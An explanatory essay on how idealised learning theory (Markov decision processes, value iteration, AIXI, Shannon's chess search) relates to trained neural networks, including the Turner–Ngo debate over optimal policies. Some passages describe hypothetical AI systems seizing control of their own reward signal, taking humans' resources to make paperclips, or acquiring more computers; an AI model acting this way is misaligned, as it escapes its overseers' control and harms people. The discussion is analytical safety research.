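# Idealised learning theory and practical learning systems

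## Solvable models of learning and the systems people train

Learning theory is the mathematical study of programs that improve with data. Its theorems concern questions such as how fast a program improves, how much data it needs and where it ends up if it runs for long enough. These theorems are hard to prove, so researchers study simplified cases, for example a decision problem small enough for a computer to find the best solution exactly, or a neural network with infinitely many units in each layer. An idealised learning model is a learner or learning problem simplified in this way to allow proof or exact calculation.

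Most of the learning systems that companies and laboratories build are neural networks, which are functions with a large but finite number of adjustable weights. Engineers tune these weights through many small corrections, using data that no theorem describes. Such systems violate the assumptions of most theorems about learning, but a theorem's conclusion may still hold for them, at least roughly. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and what would count as evidence for it.

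Reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses actions and receives numerical rewards, clearly shows the gap between theory and practice. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026; preface dated 2020) credits the field with a strong theoretical foundation, but attributes its eye-catching successes, from the chess program Deep Blue to the Go program AlphaGo, to experiment and engineering. He leaves a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to future work.

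### Decision problems, policies and tables

Theorists usually model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes the standard version, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward *t* steps ahead has weight γ<sup>*t*</sup>, so later rewards count for less.

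A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take it. The value of a state under a policy π is the total discounted reward that the program can expect if it starts there and follows π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \text{average over runs from } s \text{ under } \pi \text{ of } \left(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^{2} r_2 + \cdots\right)$$

Here *r*<sub>0</sub> is the reward for the first action, *r*<sub>1</sub> the reward for the second, and so on.

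An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value for a given reward function. In a finite problem of this kind, at least one deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. If the reward function changes, a different policy may become optimal.

A tabular method stores a separate estimate for every state, or for every pair of state and action, so updating one doesn't change the others. Function approximation computes values or actions from shared parameters, as a neural network does, so a single update changes many outputs. Much of the theory is about tabular methods, but nearly all the systems people care about use function approximation.

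### A problem small enough to solve

Suppose there are two states, A and B. Staying in A gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Moving from A to B gives 0 on that step and 2 on every step after it. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in A forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Being in B is worth twice as much, 20, but its rewards start one step later, so moving is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the optimal policy is to move.

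Nobody needs an algorithm for this, but an algorithm's behaviour is easy to follow here. Value iteration keeps a table with one entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state and action. The right entry is the total discounted reward from taking that action now and acting optimally from then on, and the right entries satisfy the Bellman equation, where *s*′ is the next state:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\right]$$

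The algorithm starts from any guess and sweeps through the table, replacing each entry with the right-hand side of the equation, which it computes from the old entries. The correct values are 18 for moving from A, 20 for B, and 17.2 for staying in A. (The last figure isn't 10, because the entry covers one step of staying and then a move: 1 + 0.9 × 18.) Starting from zeros, the sweeps go like this:

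| Sweeps | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 14.58 |
| 73 | 17.19 | 17.99 | 19.99 | 0.009 |

Each sweep multiplies the largest error by 0.9, so 73 sweeps bring it from 20 to below 0.01. The table gives the correct action much sooner. It still favours staying after two sweeps but favours moving after three, even though every entry is still off by more than 14.

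The error shrinks steadily because a new entry depends on the old table only through the best entry for the next state, which the update multiplies by 0.9. If every old entry is within 20 of its true value, then the best old entry is within 20 of the true best, and so every new entry is within 18 of its true value. This argument doesn't depend on the details of states A and B. Chi and colleagues state the general result that, for any finite problem with a discount factor γ below 1 and any starting table, the error after *k* sweeps is at most γ<sup>*k*</sup> times the initial error. This bound shrinks more slowly when the discount factor is closer to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, state B is worth 200, and a table that starts with all zeros takes 986 sweeps to reach the same accuracy.

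Tables are easy to reason about because each correction changes only the entry being updated, and progress can be measured by the largest error, which keeps falling. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tabular methods as understandable and backed by strong guarantees, but limited to small sets of states and actions. Value iteration requires the transition probabilities. Q-learning, a related algorithm, works without them. It adjusts one entry after each observed step, and with a table it also converges under classical conditions.

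### What the theorems promise

Value iteration has a convergence proof, meaning a proof that an algorithm approaches a stated solution if it runs long enough under stated conditions. Some convergence proofs, including this one, also give a rate. Others cover only the limit, so they do not rule out an impractically long run.

Regret is the reward a learner loses while it is still learning, compared with an optimal policy. A learner that knows nothing about B and stays in A for 100 steps before trying the other action ends up exactly 100 units behind (ignoring the discount), however well it plays afterwards. A regret bound is an upper limit on this loss for a whole class of problems.

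A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on how far a learner's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. A bound can be vacuous, meaning too loose to rule anything out. For example, every classifier gets at most 500% of new cases wrong. The classical setting is supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers, all drawn independently from one fixed source. In *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, their notes on a lecture by the theorist Sham Kakade, Chaudhry and Ren trace these bounds to the reuse of data, since one training set can be used to score every candidate rule at once. Reinforcement learning doesn't always allow this, because the program's actions determine which data it gets.

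### An input space too large for a table

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks at DeepMind to play seven Atari 2600 video games from the screen image. The input was the last four frames, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels each, or 28,224 pixels in total. If each pixel can take 256 levels of grey, there are 256<sup>28,224</sup> possible inputs, or about 10<sup>67,970</sup>. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* calculates 256<sup>100,800</sup> possibilities for one raw colour frame and compares this with the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

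These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, because almost all of the possible inputs are static that no game would display. *Playing Atari on RAM with Deep Q Learning* points out that the console has only 128 bytes of working memory. That allows about 10<sup>308</sup> settings, and a game will reach only a small part of those. But 10<sup>308</sup> is still far too many to list in a table, and the network trained on just 10 million frames. Nearly every input it meets is new, so it has to generalise from inputs it has seen.

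Mnih and colleagues still started from the solvable case. A single screen doesn't reveal everything about the state of a game, so they took the whole history of screens and actions as the state. This gives an enormous but finite Markov decision process, on which value iteration would converge. They call the approach "totally impractical" because it estimates the value of every history separately. They replaced the table of values with a network of roughly 680,000 weights, judging by the sizes of its layers, and trained it to reduce the squared difference between its output and the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The network beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. The convergence proof does not cover the network, because a correction for one screen also shifts the outputs for others, and earlier work had shown that Q-learning with a network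 could diverge.

Guarantees about the amount of data have the same limitation. In a small tabular problem, such as a maze, a learner can find a nearly optimal policy from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the number of states, a result that Chaudhry and Ren credit to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 1998. But they remark that a sample count that depends on the number of states is unacceptable for Go.

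### The usual idealisations

The Atari network makes a convenient yardstick for the assumptions that theorists most often rely on.

- Unlimited memory. A table has room for every state, however many there are. The Atari network had its 680,000 weights and four frames of history.
- Perfect optimisation. Many proofs suppose that the learner finds the exact best policy, or the exact minimum of its training error. Mnih and colleagues took small gradient steps, each on 32 remembered transitions, and stopped when the training budget ran out.
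- Worst-case or uniformly random problems. A worst-case bound has to cover the nastiest problem that fits its assumptions. Other theorems average over all reward functions as if someone had drawn them from a hat. Atari games are neither: people designed them for other people to play.
- Infinite size or time. Convergence proofs often let the number of updates go to infinity, and infinite-width theory lets the number of units in each layer grow without end. The Atari network's last hidden layer had 256 units.
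- Free access to data. Some results let the learner query any state and action at will, whereas an Atari player sees only the screens that its own play leads to.
- A model that fits. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of results on how much data learners need, many of these assume realisability (the true answer lies within the set of functions that the learner can represent) or Bellman completeness (so does the result of applying the Bellman update to any function in that set). How far the results survive when neither assumption holds is, on the survey's account, an open problem.

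No single theorem makes all of these assumptions, and some are much milder than others. Whether ten million frames are close enough to infinity may depend on the purpose.

### Three uses of a theorem

People use theorems about solvable models for at least three purposes, and a theorem that is unsuitable for one may work well for another.

If a theorem's assumptions hold, its conclusion is guaranteed without an experiment. Anyone who runs value iteration on the two-state problem can rely on 73 sweeps. If an assumption fails, the theorem no longer guarantees the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists among its common pitfalls the belief that the convergence of tabular methods carries over to neural networks. Whether any of that convergence carries over is a question about guarantees.

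Researchers can also use a theorem as a prediction, expecting its conclusion to hold roughly for a system that they know breaks its assumptions. In the two-state example, a discount factor nearer to 1 makes value iteration slower, which suggests that it should also make an Atari network slower to train. That might be right, but the proof doesn't cover networks, so only experiments can settle it. Chi and colleagues defend the study of idealised data access partly in these terms. They argue that it helps to distil design principles, set benchmarks and find the statistical limits of algorithms, and say only that these insights "might in turn guide us towards more practical and robust solutions". Worst-case bounds, generalisation bounds, infinite-width theory and theorems about optimal policies are all used as predictions about trained networks, and each prediction needs its own evidence.

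The remaining use of idealised theory is as a source of methods. The Atari algorithm is Q-learning with a network in place of the table, and *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites it as a typical case of a tabular method serving as the prototype for a large-scale one. A method can succeed in this way even when its theoretical guarantee no longer applies. Mnih and colleagues also added a memory of past transitions, which the tabular theory doesn't call for, and trained the network on them in random order, partly to keep the weights from oscillating or diverging. The scores on six games therefore suggest that the Bellman equation is a good place to look for algorithms, but they don't show how much of the success is due to the theorem and how much to the engineering. The same uncertainty applies to newer methods that start from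 an exact formula for an optimal policy and then approximate it.

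## The case for starting with models that can be solved

Researchers who prove theorems about optimal policies know that trained networks aren't optimal, but they defend the work for other reasons. Alex Turner gave several of these reasons in 2020, when he was a graduate student at Oregon State University studying which actions tend to be optimal across many different reward functions. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, told him in an online exchange that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. Turner disagreed at the time but has since come to agree with Ngo.

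### Turner's defence of optimal policies

Turner began from the fact that researchers often train agents with algorithms that have been proved to converge to the optimal policy. He conceded that these proofs cover tabular methods, which nobody uses for serious applications. But even if training never reaches the optimum, he thought people should know how an agent would behave there. Anyone who believes that a design would be dangerous at the optimum but safe everywhere training will realistically reach should have a strong explanation of why.

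He also argued that exact optimality is easier to analyse than near-optimality. In the problem with states A and B, the only optimal policy is to move to B at once, for a total of 18, but infinitely many policies come within 1 point of that. For example, a program can stay in A for one step and then move (17.2), or toss a coin at every step and move on heads (about 17.3). A theorem about near-optimal policies has to cover all of them.

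Turner saw optimal behaviour as a relaxed version of the real problem, meaning one with some of the constraints removed. He compared it to the physicist's spherical cow, and said that someone who starts with the sphere and then asks which features of real cows matter is better off than someone who refuses to think about spheres. In *Problem relaxation as a tactic* he recommends finding the simplest version of a problem that is still confusing, then adding simplifying assumptions without assuming away the whole difficulty.

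Turner's own example dates from 2018, when he was trying to define what it means for an AI system to have a harmful side effect. Assuming infinite computing power didn't help, but assuming a complete description of what humans want let him define harm as a drop in the ability to achieve it. Nobody has such a description, so he dropped the assumption and instead penalised the system for changing its ability to achieve any of a range of goals. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, he said that randomly generated goals were enough for this in small simulated worlds. In one of them, the agent can shove a box irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer path around it, and the penalty favours the longer path. By then he was less hopeful about using the method on very capable systems, but the relaxed problem had led him to an algorithm that could be run.

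Turner's remaining argument was that one can rule out a plan without knowing the best one. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would open a game, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him give checkmate in two moves. Similarly, suppose someone claims that a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips would keep humans alive to trade with them. Describing a plan that makes more paperclips, such as taking the humans' resources, is enough to reject the claim. The machine may choose a different plan, but not one that makes fewer paperclips than a plan people could think of.

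The same reasoning works in the two-state problem. Suppose B leads to further, unmapped states. Moving to B and remaining there still earns 18, so staying in A forever, which earns 10, falls at least 8 short of the optimum whatever lies beyond B. Any policy that earns less than 8 below the optimum must therefore leave A, even if it is far from perfect. This argument thus depends less on perfect optimisation than Turner's others. It does assume that the agent can find a plan at least as good as the one a person found, and that it is pursuing the reward in question, which Ngo doubted trained networks would do.

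### Solving a problem with unlimited computing power

Turner's recipe resembles an older one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Unbounded analysis* gives his case for studying programs that would need more computing power than any physical computer could have. An unlimited computer can do everything a real one can, so if nobody can say how to solve a problem on an unlimited computer, nobody can say how to solve it on a real one either. Yudkowsky takes that inability as a sign that people are confused about what work the program has to do.

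His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside it. He was right, but he believed it partly because he thought no machine could ever play chess. He wrote that a move in chess, unlike a step in arithmetic, doesn't follow necessarily from the one before. Poe was missing the idea of searching through possible moves, and he would still have needed that idea even with a faster machine.

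Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained how a machine could play perfectly by searching every possible line of play. It considers every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until every line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, picking the move with the best result for itself on its own turns and assuming the reply that is worst for it on the opponent's. With about 30 legal moves per turn and 40 moves by each side, there are roughly 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play. Shannon estimated that a machine checking one every microsecond would need over 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 10<sup>106</sup>. He also considered a "dictionary" listing the right move for each of about 10<sup>43</sup> positions, which is in effect a tabular policy.

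Neither design was feasible, so Shannon cut the search short. The practical machine looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it finds there. It counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. It then works backwards from these scores as before. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves, which are worth +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, and White picks the move worth +1.

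Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years later, after several new ideas had improved chess programs. One was alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the choice. If the program has found a move that guarantees White +1, and then finds a reply to another move that limits White to −7, it can reject that second move without checking the other replies. Alpha-beta pruning turns Turner's point about ruling out plans into an algorithm, and it works in the shortened search just as it does in the perfect one.

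Chess is a favourable case, though. Shannon chose it partly because its rules define the legal moves and the goal exactly, which makes perfect play well defined. MIRI looked for problems without this advantage. *MIRI's Approach* (2015) asks how one would program a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The computer could search for programs that predict its sensor readings, but nobody knows how to find the carbon atoms inside such a program and count the diamond. MIRI concentrated on problems that nobody could solve even by brute force, because it thought solutions would be useful whatever the design of future AI systems. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led the work, later judged that their alignment research had failed. The problems may have been too hard, but the method has had less success outside chess than in it.

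Yudkowsky also warned that mistakes in unbounded analysis go unnoticed for longer because nobody can run the code, and that a researcher can simplify away the confusing part of the problem. For example, a researcher asking how an AI system could trust an improved version of itself might assume that the system simulates its successor exactly. But the successor would then have to be smaller than the original, so the answer would not apply to the improved systems in question.

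### AIXI

The most ambitious unbounded solution is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combined two existing theories to get it. Sequential decision theory covers how to act when the probabilities are known, and Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s, supplies probabilities when they aren't. At step *k* AIXI chooses the action

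$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left[r_k+\cdots+r_m\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- *q* is a computer program that might be the agent's environment, and *U* is a universal computer that runs it. The program takes in the agent's actions *a* and puts out observations *o* and rewards *r*. The last sum covers every program that reproduces the agent's whole history and then goes on to produce the future under consideration.
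- ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves its weight, so simple environments count for more.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the final step *m*.
- The alternating maxima and sums are Shannon's backward search with an unknown world in place of the opponent. AIXI takes the best result at its own turns and a weighted average at the world's.

Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter has 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. The shorter program gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for pressing the right. The longer gives 0 for left and 10 for right. The expected reward is therefore 0.89 for left and 1.11 for right, so AIXI presses right, even though the probability of getting no reward from it is 8/9.

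No computer can calculate this formula, which Hutter called the model's "major drawback". *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points to the infinite number of environments that AIXI has to search. That alone might be manageable, because long programs have so little weight. The bigger problem is that some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no algorithm can always tell which ones. A computer could improve its estimates by running more programs for longer, but it could never determine how far off they still were.

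AIXI's defenders say that it clarified what the problem of general intelligence is. Hutter called it the first complete theory of AI in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). He meant that the formula fixes everything, whereas Bayesian statistics, for example, leaves the starting probabilities open. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes the model more carefully as "essentially uniquely defined". The choice of *U*, which affects how long each program is, is still open. In *2006* (2007), an overview of the history of AI, Jürgen Schmidhuber valued AIXI as a yardstick for practical methods. Researchers still use it that way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper limit of the Legg-Hutter score, which measures intelligence as expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. No agent can beat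 AIXI on this measure, almost by construction, since AIXI maximises the same average.

Schmidhuber also reports a guarantee more relevant to learning. In a given class of environments, the average reward of Hutter's agent approaches that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start, provided that some policy can achieve this throughout the class. The two-state problem can fail this condition because nothing leads back from B. If B might give a reward of either 2 or 0 per step, a learner can find out which only by entering B, and it can't leave if the reward is 0. No policy, including AIXI's, does as well as the informed agent in both cases.

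Yudkowsky considered AIXI a "watershed" because it made a failure impossible to explain away. Its formula adds up only reward signals, so if some action would let the agent seize control of the signal and set it to the maximum, AIXI will take that action once its programs predict the result. The designer of a vaguer proposal could have replied that this wasn't what they meant. But the formula also places the agent outside its environment, connected only through actions, observations and rewards. AIXI therefore cannot represent the possibility that it will drop an anvil on its own head, and Yudkowsky knew of no unbounded solution that could.

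### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda tries to supply some of what AIXI leaves out. She describes the programme in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a proposal to hire a third researcher alongside herself and Alex Appel. Kosoy wants a theory of agents with limited computing power. She eventually aims to prove, under clearly stated assumptions, that a particular method of keeping an AI system aligned will work.

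Some of the work studies compositional structure, meaning regularities made by combining simpler parts. Kosoy expects that a learner that exploits this structure could learn with exponentially less data and computation, and thinks this may explain why deep networks generalise. Other work extends reinforcement learning to agents that reason about their own reasoning, and to traps like the one in state B.

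The remaining strand concerns worlds with several agents. A Bayesian learner needs the true environment to be among its hypotheses, but an environment containing another learner as complicated as itself may not be among them. Kosoy hopes to avoid this problem with infra-Bayesianism, in which the agent works with a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them. These are aims more than results about existing networks. The group is also small, and spent about $400,000 in the year before the proposal, which raised no money.

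### What a lower bound rules out

Some theorems about simple problems apply exactly to harder ones. Consider a lock with 20 switches, each up or down, which opens for a single setting. As a decision problem, it has one state and 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 actions, one for each setting. A failed try reveals only that this setting is wrong. If the correct setting is chosen at random, every method needs at least 524,288 tries on average, so every method does at least that badly on some setting. This is a lower bound, a proved minimum on the work needed to solve a class of problems.

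Now take any wider class *W* that contains all of these locks, such as the class of all decision problems with pictures as input (a camera can be pointed at a lock). Let *T*(*M*, *p*) be the average number of tries that method *M* needs on problem *p*. If *S* is the set of locks, then for every method

$$\max_{p\in W}T(M,p)\;\geq\;\max_{p\in S}T(M,p)\;\geq\;524{,}288$$

The first inequality holds because adding problems to a set can't lower its maximum. It holds whether *M* uses a table or a neural network. Guarantees of success, by contrast, carry over only from *W* to the locks, because a method that works on the locks may fail on other problems in *W*.

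A lower bound of this sort limits only methods that have to handle every problem in the class. If each switch had a light showing whether it was set correctly, two tries would be enough, the first with all the switches up and the second with the wrong ones flipped. The bound doesn't apply to a method meant only for locks with lights, even if that method would be hopeless without them. So before applying a lower bound to a practical system, one has to know whether its problems come with something like the lights, which the proof can't show.

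### Simplify now, restore the detail later

Apart from lower bounds, most of these defences rely on what philosophers of science call Galilean idealisation. Galileo worked out how bodies would fall without air resistance and treated resistance as a correction to make afterwards. The practice is respectable, but its users have to expect that the missing details can be put back, and that the conclusion will then either hold or change by an amount that somebody can work out.

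Sometimes it is easy to restore a detail that the model left out. Suppose that the move from A to B fails one time in ten, and the program has to try again on the next step. The value of moving falls from 18 to about 17.8, still far more than 10, so the optimal policy stays the same. Shannon restored a much larger detail when he gave his machine a limited search, and the calculation kept its form but lost its guarantee of perfect play. Similarly, Schmidhuber's *The New AI* replaces AIXI's incomputable weights with the Speed Prior, which a computer can approximate. The resulting agent still learns to predict its environment, but the proof covers only environments to which the Speed Prior gives enough weight.

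Turner told Filan in 2021 that optimal policies were "pretty unrealistic in real world settings" and that his paper on them shouldn't, by itself, change anyone's mind much about the risk from real AI systems. He wanted to extend the results to agents that see only part of the world, that are uncertain about how it works, or whose goals depend on a limited set of features. He also said he had extended them in unpublished work to several kinds of agent that don't optimise perfectly.

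In a harder case, the simplification removes the cause of the behaviour under study. Filan raised an old example, a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible. People expect it to acquire more computers, because it can't work out the digits fast enough with the ones it has. But an optimal policy simply writes down the correct digits, so it has no use for more computers. Turner thought perfect optimality was only part of the problem, and that the model also needed a way for the agent to think about its own thinking. On either view, a small correction to the optimal policy won't explain why the machine would acquire more computers.

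## The case that solvable models describe something else

Richard Ngo accepted that every model leaves something out, but in his exchange with Turner he objected that optimal policies are models of the wrong thing. If he is right, adding the missing details one at a time, as one can add air resistance to a model of a falling object, will never turn an optimal policy into an accurate model of a trained agent.

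Ngo began with the optimal policy for a human, judged by reproductive fitness, which would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for leaving descendants. Someone with that brain would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. Ngo thought this was irrelevant to predicting or changing what real people do.

### Cheat sheets and skill

Ngo wrote that optimal tabular policies "are not skill at a task, they are a cheat sheet", and that the two look alike only in very simple cases. He described AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, as brute-force search, which looks like intelligence only in the infinite limit.

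A neural network, with its shared weights, is more like a child who has learned long multiplication than like a printed multiplication table. If the table stops at 12 × 12, it gives the same answers as the child up to that point, but only the child can work out that 13 × 14 is 182. Their errors also differ. A misprint spoils one entry, while forgetting to carry spoils a whole family of products. Even an infinite table, which would match a perfect multiplier everywhere, would not teach anyone how the child works or which mistakes to expect.

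The charge fits AIXI less well. AIXI favours short programs, so it can make predictions about situations it has never encountered, which a cheat sheet can't do. But it does this by running every possible program, and Ngo's point was that nothing in a brain or a trained network works like that.

He compared both idealisations to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The paper argues against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever a person types. Blockhead's programmers fix the length of the conversation, say an hour. They list every string of letters and spaces that a judge could type first, and write one sensible reply to each. They then do the same for everything the judge could type after each reply, and so on until the hour is up. The finished machine is a tabular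 policy for conversation, which looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

Blockhead can converse, but it has "the intelligence of a juke-box". Nobody could build it, because with 26 letters and a space there are about 10<sup>143</sup> possible opening remarks of 100 characters. Block agreed that the machine was impossible, and said in a forum comment, posted as NedBlock (2010), that his point was conceptual.

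Ngo thought that most people in his field would roll their eyes at anyone who used Blockhead to draw conclusions about intelligence, and that they then used abstractions just as far from reality. This is a little unfair to Block. He was denying that good conversation guarantees intelligence, and one imaginable exception is enough to refute a guarantee. He didn't use Blockhead's stored replies to predict how real speakers behave. His conclusion in fact helps Ngo, because if Block is right, two systems can behave identically even though only one of them thinks. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes that conclusion in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He argues that Blockhead is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, which means it would not behave quite like an intelligent speaker.

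### When a limit is informative

We can learn about real systems from an infinite or perfect one only if behaviour near the limit resembles behaviour at the limit. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) uses two ways of stretching a ball of radius 1 to show that this resemblance can fail even in elementary geometry.

Lengthen the ball into a capsule, a cylinder with round ends. As the capsule grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good guide to long capsules. Now stretch the ball into a longer and longer ellipsoid, like a rugby ball. The shape it approaches is the same infinite cylinder, but its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The cylinder's ratio is about 15% too low for a very long ellipsoid, and making the ellipsoid longer doesn't help. If *S<sub>n</sub>* is the *n*th system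 in such a sequence, *S*<sub>∞</sub> the infinite system and *P* the property of interest, then the infinite system is a reliable guide to the large ones only if

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P(S_n)=P(S_\infty)$$

Even when this holds, the limit may be too far away to matter. If the lock with 20 switches guards a prize that outweighs everything else, the optimal policy sets all 20 correctly on the first try. A learner that works through the settings in random order has about one chance in a thousand of opening the lock within 1,000 tries. The limit is correct because the learner eventually opens the lock, but this happens too late for most practical purposes.

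Turner accepted something like this during the exchange. Ngo had joked that Turner could only model the cow as a sphere by making it infinitely heavy, so that what looked like a cow rolling downhill was really a cow swallowing the hill. Turner replied with an example in which the laws of physics would turn anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions into a god. Performing those actions would be optimal for almost any goal, but he called it bad reasoning to conclude that real agents will perform them, because a clever agent needn't be omniscient.

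A program that earns close to the maximum reward won't necessarily behave like an optimal one either. In the problem with states A and B, a program that earns nearly the maximum must leave A, but only because staying there earns so much less. If the reward in B is cut from 2 per step to 1.12, moving earns only 10.08, against 10 for staying, so a program can earn 99% of the maximum without ever leaving A. A theorem about what optimal policies do therefore carries over to near-optimal ones if every policy that does something else earns much less, and if training gets close enough to the optimum to rule those policies out. Applying the theorem to a trained system requires an argument that both conditions hold.

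Ngo also denied that people need to understand optimal policies before they can understand others. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing it, was not going to take over the world. Understanding optimal play wouldn't have helped him, since a decision problem that contains only StarCraft doesn't include the rest of the world. The claim rests on knowledge of the program itself, such as what it can observe and which actions it can take.

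The AlphaStar example is easy because hardly anybody would have disputed the claim. Ngo's harder example was a computer emulation of a human, running in a simulation of the environment in which humans evolved. He believed that theorising about optimal behaviour would harm people's ability to work out whether the emulation is safe, how to make it safer, and what happens if they keep selecting for intelligence. Turner said at the time that he couldn't see why. The AlphaStar example doesn't explain it, because it shows only that people can do without optimal policies, not that theorising about them does harm.

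### Turner's change of mind

Turner later accepted the stronger claim too. In a note added to the exchange, he wrote that Ngo had been right, and that not listening to him was a serious error that had made his own work much less useful. In May 2023 he put a warning at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the post that presented his theorems about optimal policies. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend). He expected it to damage the intuitions of readers who hadn't already absorbed his later view of what reward does in training.

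He didn't withdraw the theorems. He still thinks they are interesting, but now as results about an agent's internal goals rather than about optimal policies for a reward function. Suppose a trained system has come to score possible futures by its own standards, expressed in its own concepts, and chooses the plan with the best score. The theorems might then apply to that planning process, with the learned standards in place of the programmer's reward function. Researchers would have to study a given network to find out whether it plans this way.

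Ngo first objected to the assumption of optimality, and argued only later in the exchange that the goals an agent learns may differ from the reward used in training. The 2023 warning is mostly about the second problem. The two are separable, because an agent could pursue reward badly or pursue some other goal very well. Turner's follow-up work moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically, but it still consists of theorems about simplified agents. Because he had the most reason to defend his original idealisation, his change of mind is strong evidence that it was the wrong one, but much weaker evidence against idealising in general.

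### Looking under the street light

Another worry about solvable models is that they draw researchers away from methods that work. This worry came up in a public quarrel at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, at the end of 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht had won an award for an influential older paper, and Rahimi used the acceptance speech to criticise the field. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that he said, "Machine learning has become alchemy." He meant that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody understood.

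Yann LeCun, then at Facebook and a pioneer of neural networks, found Ali Rahimi's argument insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he pointed out that engineers have usually been ahead of theorists. The telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. In his view, theorists naturally study simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only once they have practical importance. He compared sticking to methods because they can be analysed, while ignoring others that work better, to looking for lost car keys under the street light "knowing you lost them someplace else".

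Rahimi and Recht disagreed with LeCun less than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "math for math's sake won't help" and that he respected people who could build working systems by intuition. He wanted them to pass on what they knew through simple experiments and simple theorems, because newcomers saw only whole models that worked as if by magic. He and Recht went further in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), where they said that by rigour they chiefly meant better experiments. Their ideal was the physicist who runs controlled experiments to explain a complex system, and they complained that in machine learning "empiricism" had come to mean beating benchmarks. LeCun wanted better theory, and he organised workshops to bring mathematicians into the subject.

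The addendum also points out that engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent, the usual method of small corrections, can train it. As a result, a faster optimiser that reaches a lower training error can produce a network that does worse on new data. A theorist who studies the optimiser only as a way to minimise error would expect the faster one to be better, because even a correct theorem about its speed leaves out the fact that people chose these networks for how well they work with the slower method.

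*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, concedes that LeCun is right about practical goals but argues that someone who wants to map the terrain rather than find the keys can reasonably begin under the streetlight and then extend the light. The post compares machine learning with cryptography, which it describes as another kind of alchemy until Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman gave it foundations. This is a fair defence of theory as a long-term project, but it assumes that work on solvable cases will eventually extend to practical ones, which Ngo doubted about optimal policies.

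### Did the preference for theory hold back neural networks?

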